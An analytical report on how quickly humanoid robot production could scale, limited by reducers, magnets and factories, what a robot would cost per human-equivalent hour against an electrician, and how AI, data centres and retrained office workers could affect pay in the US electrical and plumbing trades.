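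Wartime production is an imperfect guide to how fast robot fleets could grow, because governments could order car factories to make tanks and robot companies have no such power. But a machine that could replace most manual workers might attract more money than any of these wartime products did.

### Factories and parts

Historical growth rates don't show whether a particular part would run out, so Denain and Rivière also work out what robot makers would need, starting with factories. With unlimited money, a Chinese company could build one in six to nine months, although ten to twelve months is more usual. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new factory takes over two years, but a company can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months.

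Denain and Rivière base the size of these factories on Agility Robotics' plant in Oregon, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume that it will reach 60% of this target, or 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot that car factories achieve. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

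Those numbers are manageable for a large industry, but they are based on Agility's target, and the plant now makes at most 500 robots a year. At its present output per square foot, 10 million robots would need more than twelve times as much space. The similarity to car factories makes the lower space estimate more believable.

The supply of parts limits growth more tightly. The table shows how many humanoids a year the world's current output of each part could supply if robot makers bought all of it. The last row is the same calculation for NdPr, based on the 87 million kilograms sold in 2024 and 0.92 kilograms per robot.

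| Part or material | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (harmonic drives) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |
| NdPr for magnets | about 95 million |

Reducers are therefore by far the tightest constraint. The robot in this calculation has six planetary reducers, for joints that carry a lot of weight, and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal ones a year. Very dexterous hands could at least triple the number of reducers per robot, and finger joints need much smaller ones than suppliers usually make. A humanoid for electrical work might need such hands, although simple grippers have done better than many roboticists expected.

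Reducer production can expand faster than new mines can open. The parts must be accurate to a few micrometres, but the factories don't need clean rooms like those used to make chips. The Chinese supplier Leaderdrive went from almost nothing to about 10% of the harmonic-drive market within a few years and is adding capacity for another million a year, according to Interesting Engineering. Denain and Rivière expect world output of reducers to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans. After a surge in demand, output might grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

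Given these limits, they think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year seems clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands. These figures are lower than the wartime range because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories.

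The figures are also rates of production at the end of 2030, so fewer robots would be in use than a reader might assume. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year, companies would make about 2 to 3 million robots over the three years in the clearly achievable case, and 4.5 to 7.5 million in the plausible one. A slow first year would lower both totals.

Most market forecasts are much lower because they don't assume a sudden leap in ability. IDC (2026), a research firm, expects shipments to pass 510,000 in 2030. Wang expects large-scale use of humanoids to become commercially worthwhile only after 2032, with over 700,000 a year being put to practical work by 2035. If these forecasts are right, a lack of customers will limit robot makers for longer than a shortage of parts.

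### Reducers and Western robot makers

Alden, the source of the magnet weight estimates used in the NdPr row, thinks reducers don't limit Western robot makers. This is compatible with Denain and Rivière's apparently opposite view because the two views apply to different production volumes.

Western humanoids mostly use harmonic drives, also called strain wave gears. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems has 80 to 85% of the world market for these, so a Western company can buy them without a Chinese export licence. Western companies also need few of them now. Figure and Agility each shipped about 150 humanoids in 2025, according to Interesting Engineering. If each robot contained 30 harmonic drives, 10,000 robots would need 300,000, or 2.5% of the 12 million the world makes each year. A million robots would need 30 million, two and a half times current world output.

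At today's volumes, being refused a licence for magnets can stop a Western maker even if it has all the reducers it needs. A company that wants to build a million robots a year will also be limited by the supply of reducers, unless it makes its own. Tesla, which is aiming for that number, already makes many of its parts.

Choosing larger motors with less gearing would ease a shortage of reducers but worsen one of magnets.

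### Converting the world's car factories

Benjamin Todd gives a far higher estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He imagines robots that can substitute for people in physical jobs, and suggests that car companies could switch to making them, as they switched to tanks and planes in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms in total at 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that capacity went to 80-kilogram robots, factories could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years.

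The estimate assumes that a kilogram of robot is as hard to make as a kilogram of car, but much of a car's weight is pressed steel and glass, while much of a robot's is motors and gears. An estimate based on floor space is very different. At the densities Denain and Rivière use, the factories that make 90 million cars would make only about 81 million humanoids.

Tesla's plans are closer to Todd's ratio. It is putting a line meant to make a million robots a year where it used to build the Model S and Model X. Excluding its two best-selling models, Tesla made only about 50,000 vehicles in the year to March 2026. The new line would therefore make at least 20 robots for every car the old lines recently made, though the old lines may have been running below capacity. Tesla has shown that it can convert a car factory within months, but not yet that the converted factory can make robots at anything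 near the planned rate.

The supply of magnets is a more serious objection. At 0.92 kilograms of NdPr each, building a billion robots a year would take 920 million kilograms annually, over ten times what the world sold in 2024. Even building Todd's unrounded number of robots would take almost nine times the 2024 total. Closing the car factories would free the magnets that now go into electric cars, but those would be enough for only about nine million robots. The rest would require new refineries, magnet plants and mines, and mines take about eight years on average to open.

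The reducer shortage would be even larger relative to current supply, since a billion robots would need about 2,000 times as many reducers as are now available. Reducer factories are quicker to build than mines, though, so the magnet shortage could still last longer. Designers might use ferrite motors for most joints, but Todd's five-year timeline would leave little time to redesign the robots and build the plants.

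Todd acknowledges that another input could hold production back and asks readers who know about manufacturing to correct him. He also calculates that, without the car factories, output would take about 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots to a billion if it doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years. He expects AI and robots to shorten this time by helping to build the factories.

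### Robots that build robots

Once robots can do factory and construction work, each new batch can help make the next. In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that the number of robots might then double in about a year, given cheap AI to direct the work and today's physical technology. The most recent doubling took six years.

Davidson and Hadshar get this figure in two ways. The first compares the value American manufacturers add each year with the value of their buildings and machines. In 2022 manufacturers added about 48 cents for each dollar of buildings and machines, so a factory that made only more buildings and machines would need about two years to reproduce itself. They think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

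Their other method is to estimate how soon a robot could earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much work, and the researchers double this again because AI would direct it with the skill of the best workers. Doing $240,000 of work a year, a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Including new factories and the cost of building them quickly lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing people's office work with AI shortens it again to about a year.

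The payback time depends heavily on how productive the robots are. Humanoids in Chinese factories are now half as productive per hour as people. At that rate, a robot running day and night would do $60,000 worth of work a year and take 20 months to earn back its price. Stops to cool its motors would make the payback time longer.

Binder modelled the same process for the whole American economy, divided into 71 industries. His model starts when machines can do all work and assumes they use today's production methods. It keeps the supply of consumer goods at its current level and invests the remaining output. At first the economy makes too little machinery and metal to expand quickly, so it has to build up those industries before growth reaches full speed.

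In Binder's model, if every machine runs around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Energy is harder to expand than robot production. With half of all income invested and a half-year construction delay, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

Neither calculation covers magnets separately. Binder's 71 industries are too broad to distinguish dysprosium from other mining products, so a dysprosium shortage might not show up in his model.

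Both models assume robots can already do the work of electricians and plumbers, which is a more basic problem for predicting the future of those trades. A new robot factory needs wiring, pipes and machine repairs. If robots couldn't do those jobs, the supply of electricians and plumbers would limit how fast the factories multiplied. Davidson and Hadshar expect a period before full automation in which AI directs human manual workers, including former office workers. The models are therefore best read as estimates of how quickly robots could spread once they are dexterous enough to do the manual work in at least the new factories.

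### Electricians, plumbers and everyone else who works by hand

The United States has about 1.3 million jobs for electricians and plumbers, a small number compared with the robots produced in most scenarios. But billions of people do physical work (Todd; Denain and Rivière). The table assumes a round two billion workers and shows how long each production rate would take to supply one robot per worker, ignoring robots that wear out.

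| Scenario | Humanoids a year | One for each American electrician and plumber | One for each manual worker worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in 2026 | about 54,000 | 24 years | 37,000 years |
| Wang's forecast for real work, 2035 | 700,000 | 22 months | 2,900 years |
| End of 2030, clearly achievable | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 months | 670 to 1,300 years |
| End of 2030, plausible | 5 to 10 million | 7 to 14 weeks | 200 to 400 years |
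| Todd's converted car factories | 1 billion | half a day | 2 years |

The electricians' column would matter only if the trades got every robot, which they won't. Epoch AI estimates that about two thirds of the tasks in American jobs can't be done remotely. That amounts to over 100 million jobs' worth of work, of which electricians and plumbers do a little over 1%. If American employers bought all 4.5 to 7.5 million humanoids made from 2028 to 2030 in the plausible case and divided them evenly across that work, the two trades would get roughly 55,000 to 90,000, or one for every 14 to 24 jobs. Their actual share of the world's robots would probably be smaller, since about three quarters of the humanoids delivered in 2025 went to customers in China.

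Denain and Rivière expect logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing to buy robots first, because that work doesn't need fully dexterous hands.

If robots became good enough at the trades at the end of 2027, the time needed to build them would therefore delay their spread by several years. The delay could be much shorter if that happened in the late 2030s, because companies might already have built millions of humanoids for warehouses and factories, along with the plants to make more. A new AI model could be copied to those robots almost immediately, and some of them might need only better hands to start electrical work.

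## When a robot would cost less than an electrician

Even if robots become plentiful, a contractor will buy one only if it does the work for less than an electrician would. A low purchase price isn't enough, because a robot that costs $3 an hour to own may take a whole working day to do what an electrician does in an hour.

### The cost of an hour's work

The figure to compare with an electrician's pay is the cost per human-equivalent hour (*C*), which is what it costs to get as much finished work from a robot as a person does in an hour:

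*C* = [(*P* + *I*) ÷ (*Y* × *H*) + *M* + *S*] ÷ (*v* × *q*) + *D*

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | Purchase price | $20,000 |
| *I* | Installation and set-up | $20,000 |
| *Y* | Working life | 3 years |
| *H* | Productive hours a year | 2,000 |
| *M* | Maintenance per hour of robot time | $2.40 |
| *S* | Human supervision per hour of robot time | $3.80 |
| *v* | Speed relative to a person | 0.25 |
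| *q* | Share of attempts that succeed | 0.52 |
| *D* | Extra travel and damage per human-equivalent hour | Left out at first |

The purchase price alone comes to $3.33 an hour over 6,000 hours. At a quarter of human speed, the robot needs four hours to do an hour of human work, which raises the cost to $13.33. If it succeeds in 52% of attempts, as Physical Intelligence's robots did at household tasks, it needs about 1.9 attempts for each success, and the cost rises to about $26. This assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and breaks nothing.

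American electricians earn about $30 an hour, so $26 looks competitive, but that figure leaves out most of the costs. A robot's price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it, according to Understanding AI. The example therefore adds $20,000 for installation and set-up, and 24% of the purchase price a year for maintenance. Live in the Future's *The World Built 16,000 Humanoid Robots Last Year* (2026) reaches that maintenance figure by doubling the 12% typical of industrial robots, because humanoids are more complicated. The estimate is partly guesswork, and the website says the true cost could be two or three times higher. With these two additions, the purchase price is 37% of the total before supervision.

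An electrician paid $30 an hour costs the employer about $38 an hour, if taxes, insurance and benefits add as much as they do for warehouse workers. If the electrician's time is divided among ten robots, each robot's share is $3.80 an hour. This brings the cost of a robot to $12.87 for each hour it runs, or about $99 for the work a human does in an hour.

Electricity adds only about five cents an hour of robot time. Computing is also cheap if the robot's own chips run its AI, but it could become the largest cost. In Playground's analysis, the language model that controlled robots best used $115 of computing in half an hour. At $230 an hour, it would cost more than everything else in the example combined.

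### Pay and prices today

Customers pay more than the $38 an hour that an electrician costs the employer, because the contractor's charge also covers the van, the office and the time spent travelling and preparing quotes. A contractor with robots would still have most of those overheads, so a robot that cost $99 an hour would not break even if the contractor charged $100 an hour.

Data centres could be an exception. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that some electricians now earn $260,000 a year. That is $130 an hour over 2,000 hours, though they may well work longer. At that rate, a slow and unreliable robot could already be worth buying if it could do the job.

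Live in the Future estimates that a warehouse robot would cost $4.56 an hour, compared with $25 for a worker. This assumes the robot works 6,000 hours a year at human speed and never fails. At half a person's efficiency, which is what humanoids manage in Chinese factories, it would cost about $9 per human-equivalent hour, still much less than the worker. At the speed and success rate in the electrician example, it would cost $35.

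1X does charge $20,000 for a household robot, but that price is not typical, and the robot has not yet been shown to work reliably for three years. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* puts the cost of today's prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000 and says it must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 before humanoids can compete with people in most industries. Unitree sells humanoids for under $10,000, but McKinsey says they can carry almost nothing. Costs are falling quickly, by 40% in a year according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited by Live in the Future.

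### Which term matters most

The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the row that combines speed and success.

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $99 |
| Purchase price falls to $10,000 | $77 |
| Robot lasts six years | $73 |
| Success rate rises to 99% | $52 |
| Speed rises to half a person's | $49 |
| Success rate of 99% and half a person's speed | $26 |
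| Robot works only 1,000 hours a year | $169 |
| Each robot needs its own supervisor | $362 |
| Purchase price is $150,000 | $386 |

Once robots cost around $20,000, speed and reliability matter more than a further fall in price, because they affect every hourly cost, including supervision. A tenfold rise in magnet prices would add only about $5 to the $99, not counting maintenance.

Supervision can cost more than the robot. At a quarter of human speed and 52% success, it takes eight robots to do as much work as one electrician. An electrician who supervises fewer than eight would therefore get more done by working alone, even if the robots were free. Live in the Future cites figures from Agility's robots at Amazon showing that one person can supervise 8 to 12 robots in a warehouse. Those robots are all in one building, but ten robots doing household repairs would be in ten different homes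 and would have to be supervised remotely.

With ten robots per supervisor and a 99% success rate, a robot would match the electrician's $38 at about a third of human speed. With only four robots per supervisor, it would have to work at about half human speed. A robot could therefore be much slower than an electrician and still be cheaper, but it would have to be reliable enough that people could mostly leave it alone. At a tenth of human speed, the slow end of what Physical Intelligence's robots managed, it would cost $129 even if it never failed.

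### Damage and long visits

The remaining term, *D*, covers costs that come with the job. Suppose one job in 50 ends with $2,000 of damage that an electrician would not have caused. That adds an average of $40 to each job, or $10 an hour if the job would take an electrician four hours. Travel costs roughly the same for a robot as for an electrician, unless a person has to drive the robot there and carry it upstairs. If that person then waits for it to finish, the robot probably saves no money.

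The formula also leaves out the disruption that slow work causes. A consumer unit that an electrician replaces in four hours would take the example robot about 31 hours, and the home would have no electricity for most of that time. The robot couldn't recharge from the house either, and McKinsey says most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge. Few families would accept this without a large discount, but a contractor fitting out an empty building could leave the robot working overnight.

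### Small firms and varied jobs

A small electrical firm's robot would work far fewer hours than a factory's, because it would spend time travelling and waiting, and because most people don't want repairs done at night. Halving the robot's productive hours raises the cost by about 70%. Small firms could rent robots by the day, as they already do with other expensive tools, but they would have to plan ahead, which is difficult with emergency repairs.

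Varied work also makes a robot more expensive to set up. Understanding AI describes a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that took about 40 seconds to move each box to a chute. Its maker had to spend five minutes training it on each new product. That is little time for a product that the warehouse will ship thousands of times, but an electrician may see a particular old fitting once in a career. According to Understanding AI, companies now choose tasks that vary too much for conventional machines but not for current AI. Repairs in old houses usually vary too much even for current AI.

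Automation can also remain uneconomic long after it becomes possible. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an estimate that for some tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Costs that halve every year fall about a thousandfold in ten years, so a system for these tasks must now cost vastly more than the labour it would save.

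A general-purpose robot could become worthwhile sooner than a specialized machine, because the developer can spread the cost of training over every firm that buys one.

### Do high wages lead to more automation?

Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, tested Hicks's idea that expensive labour encourages invention. They used words such as "robot" and "labor" in European patents to find the kinds of machinery in which automation is common, and then counted patents for those kinds of machinery worldwide. Machine makers respond to the wages their customers pay rather than the wages they pay their own workers, so the researchers inferred where each company's customers were from the countries in which it had taken out patents before 1995.

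The sample covered 3,236 companies from 1997 to 2011. When low-skill wages in a company's markets rose by 1%, it filed 2 to 5% more automation patents two years later. Wages had no such effect on the companies' other machinery patents, so a general boom in machinery is an unlikely explanation. Germany also reduced labour costs by reforming its labour market between 2003 and 2005, and foreign companies that relied heavily on German customers then produced fewer automation inventions.

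Higher wages for graduates had the opposite effect, of about the same size. Hémous and colleagues explain that automated machinery needs skilled people to program and maintain it, so it is less attractive when their wages are high. Electricians don't clearly belong to either group. Most have more education than the study's low-skill workers, who had not finished high school, although the researchers say that pay for workers in the middle moves closely with low-skill pay. Some electricians also maintain factory robots, and paying them more makes those robots more expensive to run.

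A shortage of workers can encourage employers to use robots, just as a rise in wages can. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) compared how quickly countries' workforces aged with how many robots they installed between 1993 and 2014. Workers over 56 do less manual factory work, so an ageing country runs short of people for it. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the differences in robot adoption between countries. When the ratio of older to younger workers rose by 10 percentage points, a country added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of three.

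Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether robots had caused the ageing instead, for example by driving young workers abroad. They predicted each country's ageing from its past birth rates and got a similar result. They calculate that if the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would be half as large.

More recent evidence supports this. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, compares similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders. A 10% rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average rate. If 100 in every 10,000 firms would have bought robots anyway, eight more would buy them after the increase. The researchers identified adopters by their robot imports, in a sample of about 240,000 manufacturers from 1992 to 2021 (Fortune (2026)).

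### Whether the trades would respond like factories

All three studies are about manufacturing, where a machine can repeat one task for years. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing had the strongest effect in industries with more tasks that machines could do. Nain and Wang found that an increase in automation patents was associated with a lower share of wages for low-skilled workers where tasks were easy to automate. They found no significant link with these workers' employment outcomes where tasks were hard to automate. Repair work in old houses is hard to automate for now, so high pay will probably have less effect on automation there than in factories.

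However, electricians' pay may have little effect on when a suitable robot is invented. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing countries export automation machinery to the rest of the world. If high wages in Korean factories or German warehouses make it profitable to develop a dexterous robot, an American electrical contractor can buy it too. The contractor's labour costs would then mainly determine how soon it buys one.

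Inventors also respond to wages much faster than their inventions become usable robots. The patent study found that wages had their largest effect after about two years, whereas Rodney Brooks, quoted in Understanding AI, has rarely seen a new technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years.

Nursing homes resemble the trades more than factories do, because the work is varied and takes place around the customers. Japanese homes with robots had 3 to 8% more staff than those without, according to Stanford FSI's *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan’s Aging Society*. The homes with robots also seemed better managed, which could explain both the robots and the extra staff. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by using regional differences in robot subsidies. It found that robots made it easier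 to keep staff and increased the number of carers and nurses on flexible contracts.

Those robots did only part of the job. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that employment was most closely linked with monitoring robots, which don't replace a carer's hands. The result suggests that a robot that drills holes or carries cable might help electrical firms keep their staff, but we can't infer much from it about what would happen if a robot could do the whole job.

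### Investment in robots

Investors are already betting heavily on robots that can do manual work. The company Figure was valued at $39 billion in its latest funding round, according to Live in the Future. At an average price of $30,000, the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would have sold for about $480 million in total, about an eightieth of Figure's valuation. A valuation is not spending, but companies also have real costs, including Figure's billion dollars for recordings of chores and Tesla's new production line. 1X has opened a factory in California and aims to make 100,000 robots by 2027.

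McKinsey counts about 50 companies with plans for humanoids, of which fewer than ten have reached large pilots or early commercial use. Most early pilots are in manufacturing and logistics, so investment in humanoids is better evidence that manual labour in general is worth replacing than that anyone is trying to replace electricians.

High wages aren't the only reason for investment in humanoid robots. China launched more than 35 new humanoid models in 2024, far more than any other region, even though its factory wages are much lower than American ones. McKinsey attributes this to government direction and a large network of parts suppliers.

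### Work that AI might leave to people

Restrepo argues that even AI able to do every job might leave some of them to people, because it would be more valuable elsewhere. In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q* ÷ *α*,

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power devoted to the work, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy as part of *Q* and assumes that AI can control whatever machines it needs. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. That makes it possible to automate everything, but not necessarily worthwhile.

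The model puts a ceiling on wages. If each unit of computing power adds *A* to the economy's output, employers won't pay a worker more than *A* × *α* for long, because they could buy the computing power instead. In the trades, the human-equivalent cost of a robot sets the ceiling. At $99 an hour, it doesn't hold down the wages of an electrician who costs $38. If robots reached 99% success and half of human speed, the ceiling would fall to $26.

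Some supplementary work, meaning work the economy can grow without, may stay with people, but only because workers are already plentiful and their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile. If electricians' pay rose above the cost of a robot, automating their work would become worthwhile. Lichtenberg's headline that AGI "won't automate most jobs" overstates the paper's claim, which is only that much of today's work may never be automated.

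Much of electricians' work is probably not supplementary anyway. Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work, which growth depends on, include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and sheltering people. Electricians in factories and power stations clearly do such work, and repairing the wiring in homes may count as sheltering people. In the model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated, because as AI expands everything else, any work that still depends on a fixed number of people becomes increasingly valuable.

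*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one assumption of Restrepo's model, so that some essential physical work can never be automated. Workers' share of national income then stays constant instead of shrinking towards zero. If physical work is only expensive to automate, this protection is temporary. In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over office work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

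The 92 years should not be taken as a forecast. The example assumes that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing as an hour of office work. It also treats an estimate of the world's AI capacity per second as the total for a year. Correcting this second error alone would reduce the 92 years to about six.

### What the model implies for electricians' pay

Restrepo shows that workers would earn at least as much in total after AGI as before it. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they do today. Thompson and colleagues consider this much less certain. They point out that wages have fallen in the past when automation took over workers' most expert tasks, and that scarce materials such as rare earths could still limit growth. A zone without AGI would have to compete for these materials with outside buyers who could pay far more.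 Restrepo's result also covers only total wages, so pay in a particular trade could still fall.

How electricians' pay changes depends on what holds automation back. If knowledge is the obstacle and computing power is plentiful, workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly once AI can do them all. Lichtenberg compares this premium with the high pay on data-centre projects in 2026, but that pay comes from a building boom, not from the automation of other work. If computing power is the obstacle, wages change gradually.

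The number of robots could affect electricians' pay as much as computing power does. Pay would probably fall over several years if factories still had to build the robots, but it could fall much faster if a software update made existing warehouse robots able to do electrical work.

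## Demand, new entrants and pay in the trades

AI could change what electricians and plumbers earn long before a robot can do their jobs, because it affects both how much work customers order and how many people compete for it.

### Jobs and pay today

In the United States, electricians and plumbers earn about a quarter more than the typical worker. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, including the projection for plumbers reported in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026).

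| | Electricians | Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 821,000 (2025) | 504,500 (2024) | 170.3 million (2025) |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $63,190 | $63,800 | $50,980 |
| Rise in median pay since May 2024 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Projected growth in jobs, 2025–35 | 9% | 7% | 3.5% |

Median pay in both trades rose more slowly than the national median, which is surprising if employers are badly short of workers. The bureau's survey combines three years of responses, so a sudden rise takes time to appear, and it leaves out the self-employed.

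More recently, pay has risen fast, but mainly around data centres. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a KPMG analysis of the 12 states with the most data-centre construction. Weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists there rose nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with about 4% across all industries nationwide. Electrical contractors working on non-residential buildings paid 6.7% more in early 2026 than a year before, while those working on homes paid 2.6% more, the widest gap since at least 2000.

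In the year to November, contractors who work on houses lost 27,800 jobs, while those who work on data centres, factories and offices gained 80,600. These figures cover all the building trades, not just electricians and plumbers.

In a September survey of homebuilders, the share reporting a shortage of workers averaged 47% across nine trades, higher than at any time in the housing boom of 2004 to 2006. But employers took only slightly longer to hire skilled tradespeople than office professionals, an average of 56 days compared with 54, according to an analysis by the recruiter Randstad cited by ConstructConnect, a construction data firm.

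### What the official AI categories measure

On 27 August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorted occupations into four categories of exposure to AI, from low to very high. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that the bureau combined five outside measures. Two estimate whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A third uses a survey on how ten uses of AI relate to the abilities that jobs require. The last two are based on what people have asked the chatbots Claude and Copilot to do. The bureau ranked every occupation on each measure, took one median rank for the three theoretical measures and another for the two based on use, and grouped occupations with similar results.

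None of the five measures whether a robot could do the work. Soldering a pipe scores low because a chatbot can't solder, and it would score just as low if robots that could do it perfectly were on sale. The bureau warns that low exposure doesn't mean an occupation is safe from future technology. The theoretical measures also assume AI no better than what existed in mid-2023.

Other rankings also show low exposure to AI software in these trades. Nordqvist cites a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale in which seven measures all gave plumbers minimal exposure, and Brookings, a US think tank, puts electricians below average. But such rankings share many sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent rankings would be.

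In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and acknowledges that its methods probably won't give reasonable results if progress is much faster. The bureau makes some allowance for AI, but mostly in computing, media, business and legal work, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. It treats AI mainly as a source of work for electricians, because data centres need electricity. The bureau also assumes full employment, so its projections can't show what would happen if millions of office workers needed new jobs.

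Job growth projections change a good deal even without such a shock. In one year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its ten-year growth projection for plumbers' jobs from 4% to 7%.

### Data centres and the power grid

Goldman Sachs gives some support to Jensen Huang's talk of hundreds of thousands of extra tradespeople. It estimates that the US power industry and grid will need about 500,000 more workers by 2030 (Burleigh, 2026, *Goldman Sachs says America’s energy sector will need 500,000 more workers*). About 300,000 would work in generation and 200,000 in transmission and distribution (Fortune, 2026). Brian Singer of Goldman Sachs is more worried about the second group because electricians need four years of training. An apprentice who starts in January 2027 will not qualify until 2031, although apprentices do useful work before then.

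Most of the 500,000 probably wouldn't be electricians in the sense used here. The estimate covers the whole chain of businesses that supply power. The bureau expects only 75,900 more jobs for electricians by 2035, and 58,800 more at utilities. Putting up power lines is mainly work for line installers, a separate occupation with median pay of $95,320. The total also depends on which power stations companies build. Goldman Sachs calculates that renewable energy takes over 2.5 times as much labour as fossil fuels.

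Demand for electricians could still grow much faster than the bureau expects. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds sudden jumps in demand for trade labour even under cautious assumptions about AI use. The main electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade for data centres, which would increase the number of electricians by about an eighth.

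### When the building boom ends

A data centre needs far more electricians during construction than afterwards, so high pay depends on developers starting new data centres. Peter Hanbury, a partner at the consultancy Bain, thinks four things will have to go right to justify the investment (Obando, 2026, *A $6 trillion question hangs over the AI construction boom*). Local opposition is another risk. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a count cited by the University of Florida.

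Work on the grid should last longer. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* says developers can build a data centre in under two years but may wait up to seven for a grid connection in the most crowded areas. Meeting the projected demand would take about 8,000 kilometres of new high-voltage lines a year, ten times the current pace. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* estimates that the backlog of announced American projects of all kinds amounts to almost a decade of work for today's workforce. But companies may not have ordered the work they have announced, and they can cancel projects quickly if the money runs out.

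If the boom ended suddenly, electricians from data centres would immediately compete for other work. They would have to get used to working in houses again, but would already be licensed. Pay for domestic electricians could therefore fall in a data-centre slump even though it rose little during the boom.

### Office workers who retrain

AI had displaced few office workers by mid-2025. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Those occupations have about 10 million jobs, so the net loss was about 20,000. AI has improved greatly since then, but in August 2026 the Budget Lab still found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment, according to Nordqvist.

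The bureau expects the number of office and administrative jobs to fall by 752,100 between 2025 and 2035. If one person became an electrician or plumber for every ten jobs lost, the trades would gain about 7,500 people a year, which they could easily absorb.

Much faster automation could push many more people into the trades. Epoch AI estimates that people could do 34% of American work remotely, equivalent to about 58 million jobs. If AI took over all of that work and just 1% of that many workers retrained as electricians and plumbers, 580,000 newcomers would enter trades that now have 1.3 million jobs.

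New entrants couldn't all arrive at once, because apprenticeships take years and states often require plumbers to have two to five years of experience before they work independently. Apprentices also need qualified people to supervise them, which limits the number of places. In the energy industry, 45,000 people started apprenticeships in 2024. Goldman Sachs estimates that 65,000 a year are needed, so the industry could take another 20,000 a year before it had too many.

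Pay and physical strain would put some people off, and a 50-year-old accountant might reasonably look for other work. The lowest-paid tenth of electricians earn less than $42,640, and a new apprentice with a mortgage may not be able to live on that. Electricians also kneel for long periods and lift components weighing up to 50 pounds (23 kilograms).

These obstacles protect qualified electricians more than beginners. Newcomers can compete for apprenticeships and helpers' jobs immediately, so an 18-year-old may face lower starting pay or fail to get a place years before the competition affects experienced electricians.

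### How 10% more workers would affect pay

How far pay falls depends on the elasticity of demand for labour, which is roughly the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1%. If the elasticity is *η* and everyone stays in the trade, then

new pay ÷ old pay = (*D* ÷ *L*)^(1/*η*),

where *L* is the new number of workers divided by the old number, and *D* is the same ratio for the number employers would hire at the old pay. The elasticities below are assumptions chosen to show the range.

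| Elasticity | 10% more workers, same demand | 10% more workers, 9% more demand | 10% more workers, 10% less demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −17% | −2% | −33% |
| 1 | −9% | −1% | −18% |
| 2 | −5% | −0.5% | −10% |

With an elasticity of 1 and no change in demand, an electrician earning $63,190 would lose about $5,700 a year. If demand grew by 9%, as the bureau projects for electricians' jobs by 2035, the loss would be less than $600. Pay would also fall less if some workers left the trade or potential recruits chose other jobs.

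KPMG's evidence suggests that the formula may exaggerate the effect. When immigration enforcement reduced the number of construction workers between 2008 and 2013, the affected counties built fewer homes, and the prices of new ones rose by 12 to 17% within three years. Construction wages didn't rise, possibly because the trades depend on each other, so a builder who can't find labourers finishes fewer houses and needs fewer electricians. If so, former office workers who became labourers could create work for electricians, although those who became electricians would still compete with existing ones.

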